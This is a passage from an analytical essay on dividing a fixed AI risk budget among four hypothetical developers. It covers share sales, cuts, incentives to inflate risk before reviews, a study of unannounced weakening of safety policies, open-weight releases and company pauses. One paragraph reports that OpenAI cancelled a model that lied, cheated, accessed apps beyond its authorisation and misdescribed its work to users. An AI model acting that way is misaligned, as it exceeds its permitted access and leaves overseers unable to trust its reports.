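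A purchase leads to the same shares as following current risk, but A has to pay B. If cutting one unit would cost A $50 million and B values its spare unit at $20 million, any price in between leaves both better off, and B earns something for its restraint. But developers would also have a reason to ask for larger shares than they need and sell the rest. The sale also relies on B's risk estimate being accurate. If B's real risk were 3, the total after the sale would be 11. Without the sale, A would have had to cut and the total would be 10.

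The across-the-board cut restores the reserve, but it makes B and D reduce their risk although neither caused the problem, and it leaves A with a higher limit than the one it broke. The authority could instead take 10 per cent off the old shares, counting D's as 1, which would give A 3.6, B 2.7, C 1.8 and D 0.9. A would then have to cut its risk by 28 per cent and B not at all, so the choice of starting point matters more here than the size of the cut.

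Holding A to 4 looks like the best default, because A gains nothing from exceeding its share. But it assumes that the original division was fair, and it could lock out a newcomer that is safer or more useful than A. Letting A buy B's unit afterwards would ease these problems, provided A had first complied and evaluators had checked that the unit was unused.

### A limit that moves when it binds

A critic could say that reassigning the shares defeats the purpose of having limits. A's limit was 4 while its risk was below 4. If the limit rises to 5 when A's risk reaches 5, it has never made A do anything.

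The prospect of a review can even make matters worse. Suppose the authority announces that it will divide the 10 units next year in proportion to each developer's risk at the time. If nobody's risk changes, B will get 2 again. If B lets its risk rise to 3 while the others stay put, the total becomes 11, and B's share is:

10 × 3/11 ≈ 2.7

B gains 0.7 units, and A, C and D lose them. All four can work this out, so each has a reason to grow before the review. If they all double their risk, the new shares are 5, 2, 2 and 1, the same as before, but the public has faced a risk of up to 20 units.

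There is no record of AI developers' risk shares to test this against. The closest available record is of their safety policies, which the companies revise themselves. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' policies and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of those developers. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it.

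The developers published accounts of eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. In these accounts, they did not clearly announce 252 of the changes (64 per cent). They did mention the type of commitment involved for 134 of those 252, but they did not mention the other 118 (30 per cent of all the changes) at all.

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. Developers did not clearly announce 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind's policy, for instance, once gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research. The revised version refers only to "historical rates", and the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability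 levels.

The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If all of those count as improvements, the weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up 48 per cent of the changes. The coding is another weakness. A Claude model did the first pass, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and other runs and Claude models checked the results, but no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, although two that recoded a sample came within a few percentage points of Zhu's overall rates.

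A safety policy also differs from a risk share because the company that writes it can change it without taking anything from a competitor. A weaker commitment may also be a sensible correction to a rule that did not work. The study therefore can't show that shares would loosen at the same rate, but it does make the critic's worry more credible in a system where developers set or revise their own shares.

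### Making a revised limit hold

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that these limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. Raising a limit because safeguards have improved is easier to defend than raising it because somebody has reached it. In the example, though, better safeguards would lower A's estimated risk, so A could do more within its share of 4 and would not need a higher one.

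A fixed total is the best protection against gradual loosening. If the budget stays at 10, an extra unit for A has to come from the reserve or from another developer, and B has a reason to object and the expertise to question A's figures. But the developers in the doubling example still had a reason to grow, even with a fixed total. The authority also has to stop basing new shares on current risk. It could start from the old shares and require a justification for every change.

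Publishing reasons would have limited benefit. Zhu notes that California law already requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its policy, and that the EU code requires a log of how and why a policy has changed. A general explanation can satisfy either rule without listing every change. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction, but a marked-up copy of the text also works. In one Anthropic revision with five material changes, the marked-up copy showed all five, while the written summaries left out two.

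Anthropic also keeps former safety goals online. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original wording and target date of a goal for testing its safeguards, and the dates the company completed and removed it. A complete record of changes to risk shares would be even simpler, since each entry needs only the old share, the new share, the estimate and the reason.

Shares could also expire. If A's share of 4 continued until everyone agreed on a new one, A would benefit from every delay. If the share fell by 5 per cent a month after its end date, A would want to hand over its data on time. The authority would need to suspend the reductions when it caused the delay, or developers would lose part of their shares because the authority was slow.

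All of this requires a decision-maker whom the developers can't overrule, and the leading companies disagree about who that should be. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes OpenAI's plan as an agreement between developers, with no named verifier and no penalty for breaking it. OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties test models and can block their training or release.

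Amodei's version suits a risk budget better, because an agreement among A, B, C and D would give A a vote on whether to cut its own share. A public agency would still depend on the companies for much of its information, and they would lobby it, but under a fixed total B's interests would often conflict with A's.

### Risk that nobody can take back

Reassignment assumes that a developer can lower its risk when its share is cut. Suppose C has published the weights of one model, and 1.5 of its 2 units of risk now come from copies on other people's computers. The authority can reduce C's share to 1, but even if C closes all its own services, its risk falls only to 1.5.

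If someone then finds a way to make the copies twice as dangerous, the copies carry 3 units. That leaves 7 for A, B and D, whose shares of 4, 3 and 1 add up to 8. One of them has to give up a unit because of something C did, possibly years earlier. A fine would punish C without reducing the risk.

The authority therefore has to act before the weights are public. It could charge C in advance for the highest risk it expects the copies to reach. If the expected peak were 3 and C's share were 2, C would have to buy another unit before publishing and hold it for as long as the risk lasted. C would then bear the cost of its decision to publish.

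Such a charge depends on a forecast of what strangers will do with the model over many years, so it would have to be set high. That would discourage some releases that would have turned out harmless, along with the research and competition that open models allow. The authority could return part of the charge if the danger faded, for example because software makers fixed the flaws that the copies could exploit.

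Without a charge of this kind, old releases could gradually use up the budget. If developers published one model a year and each left behind a lasting risk of 1 unit, the copies would take up all 10 units after ten years, leaving no room for models that developers could still control. Stolen weights cause the same problem, but nobody applies for permission before a theft, which is a reason to keep some of the reserve for it.

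### What developers do when they reach a limit

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Zhu, Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its voluntary commitments, but did not clearly announce 58 of the 86 material changes in that revision.

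The new condition is a serious problem for a risk budget. If A reduces its risk only when it is well ahead of B, and B does the same, neither will act when they are level, which may be when the competitive pressure to take risks is strongest. Anthropic's position is understandable for a company acting alone, because a competitor might take its customers. Shares that bind every developer would weaken this argument, since B could not take A's customers if doing so pushed B over its own limit.

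Developers sometimes hold back a release without a binding promise to do so. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. The model was expected to be better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work. OpenAI can still train the underlying model further as a basis for later ones, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

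Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the six-week delay proactive and said no particular safety risk had prompted it. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but wants development to slow down. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

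The companies described these decisions as costly. OpenAI said that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at a "real competitive cost", and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Investors may have been less worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though a single share-price movement is weak evidence about long-term harm.

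The two companies showed that they can stop a release, but A is already at 5, above its share of 4, and cancelling its next model would only prevent further growth. Getting back to 4 would be harder, because A would have to tighten the safeguards on models people already use, restrict who can use them, or withdraw some of them. If it had not done this by the end of the transition period, the authority would need the power to order A to do so.

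The authority could also reduce A's next share to offset the excess. If A has a risk of 4 for the first half of the year and 5 for the second, its risk for the year averages 4.5, which is half a unit too much. A share of 3.5 for the next year would bring the average over the two years back to 4. The reduction can't undo the danger people have already faced, but A would no longer gain by growing first and asking for a larger share afterwards.
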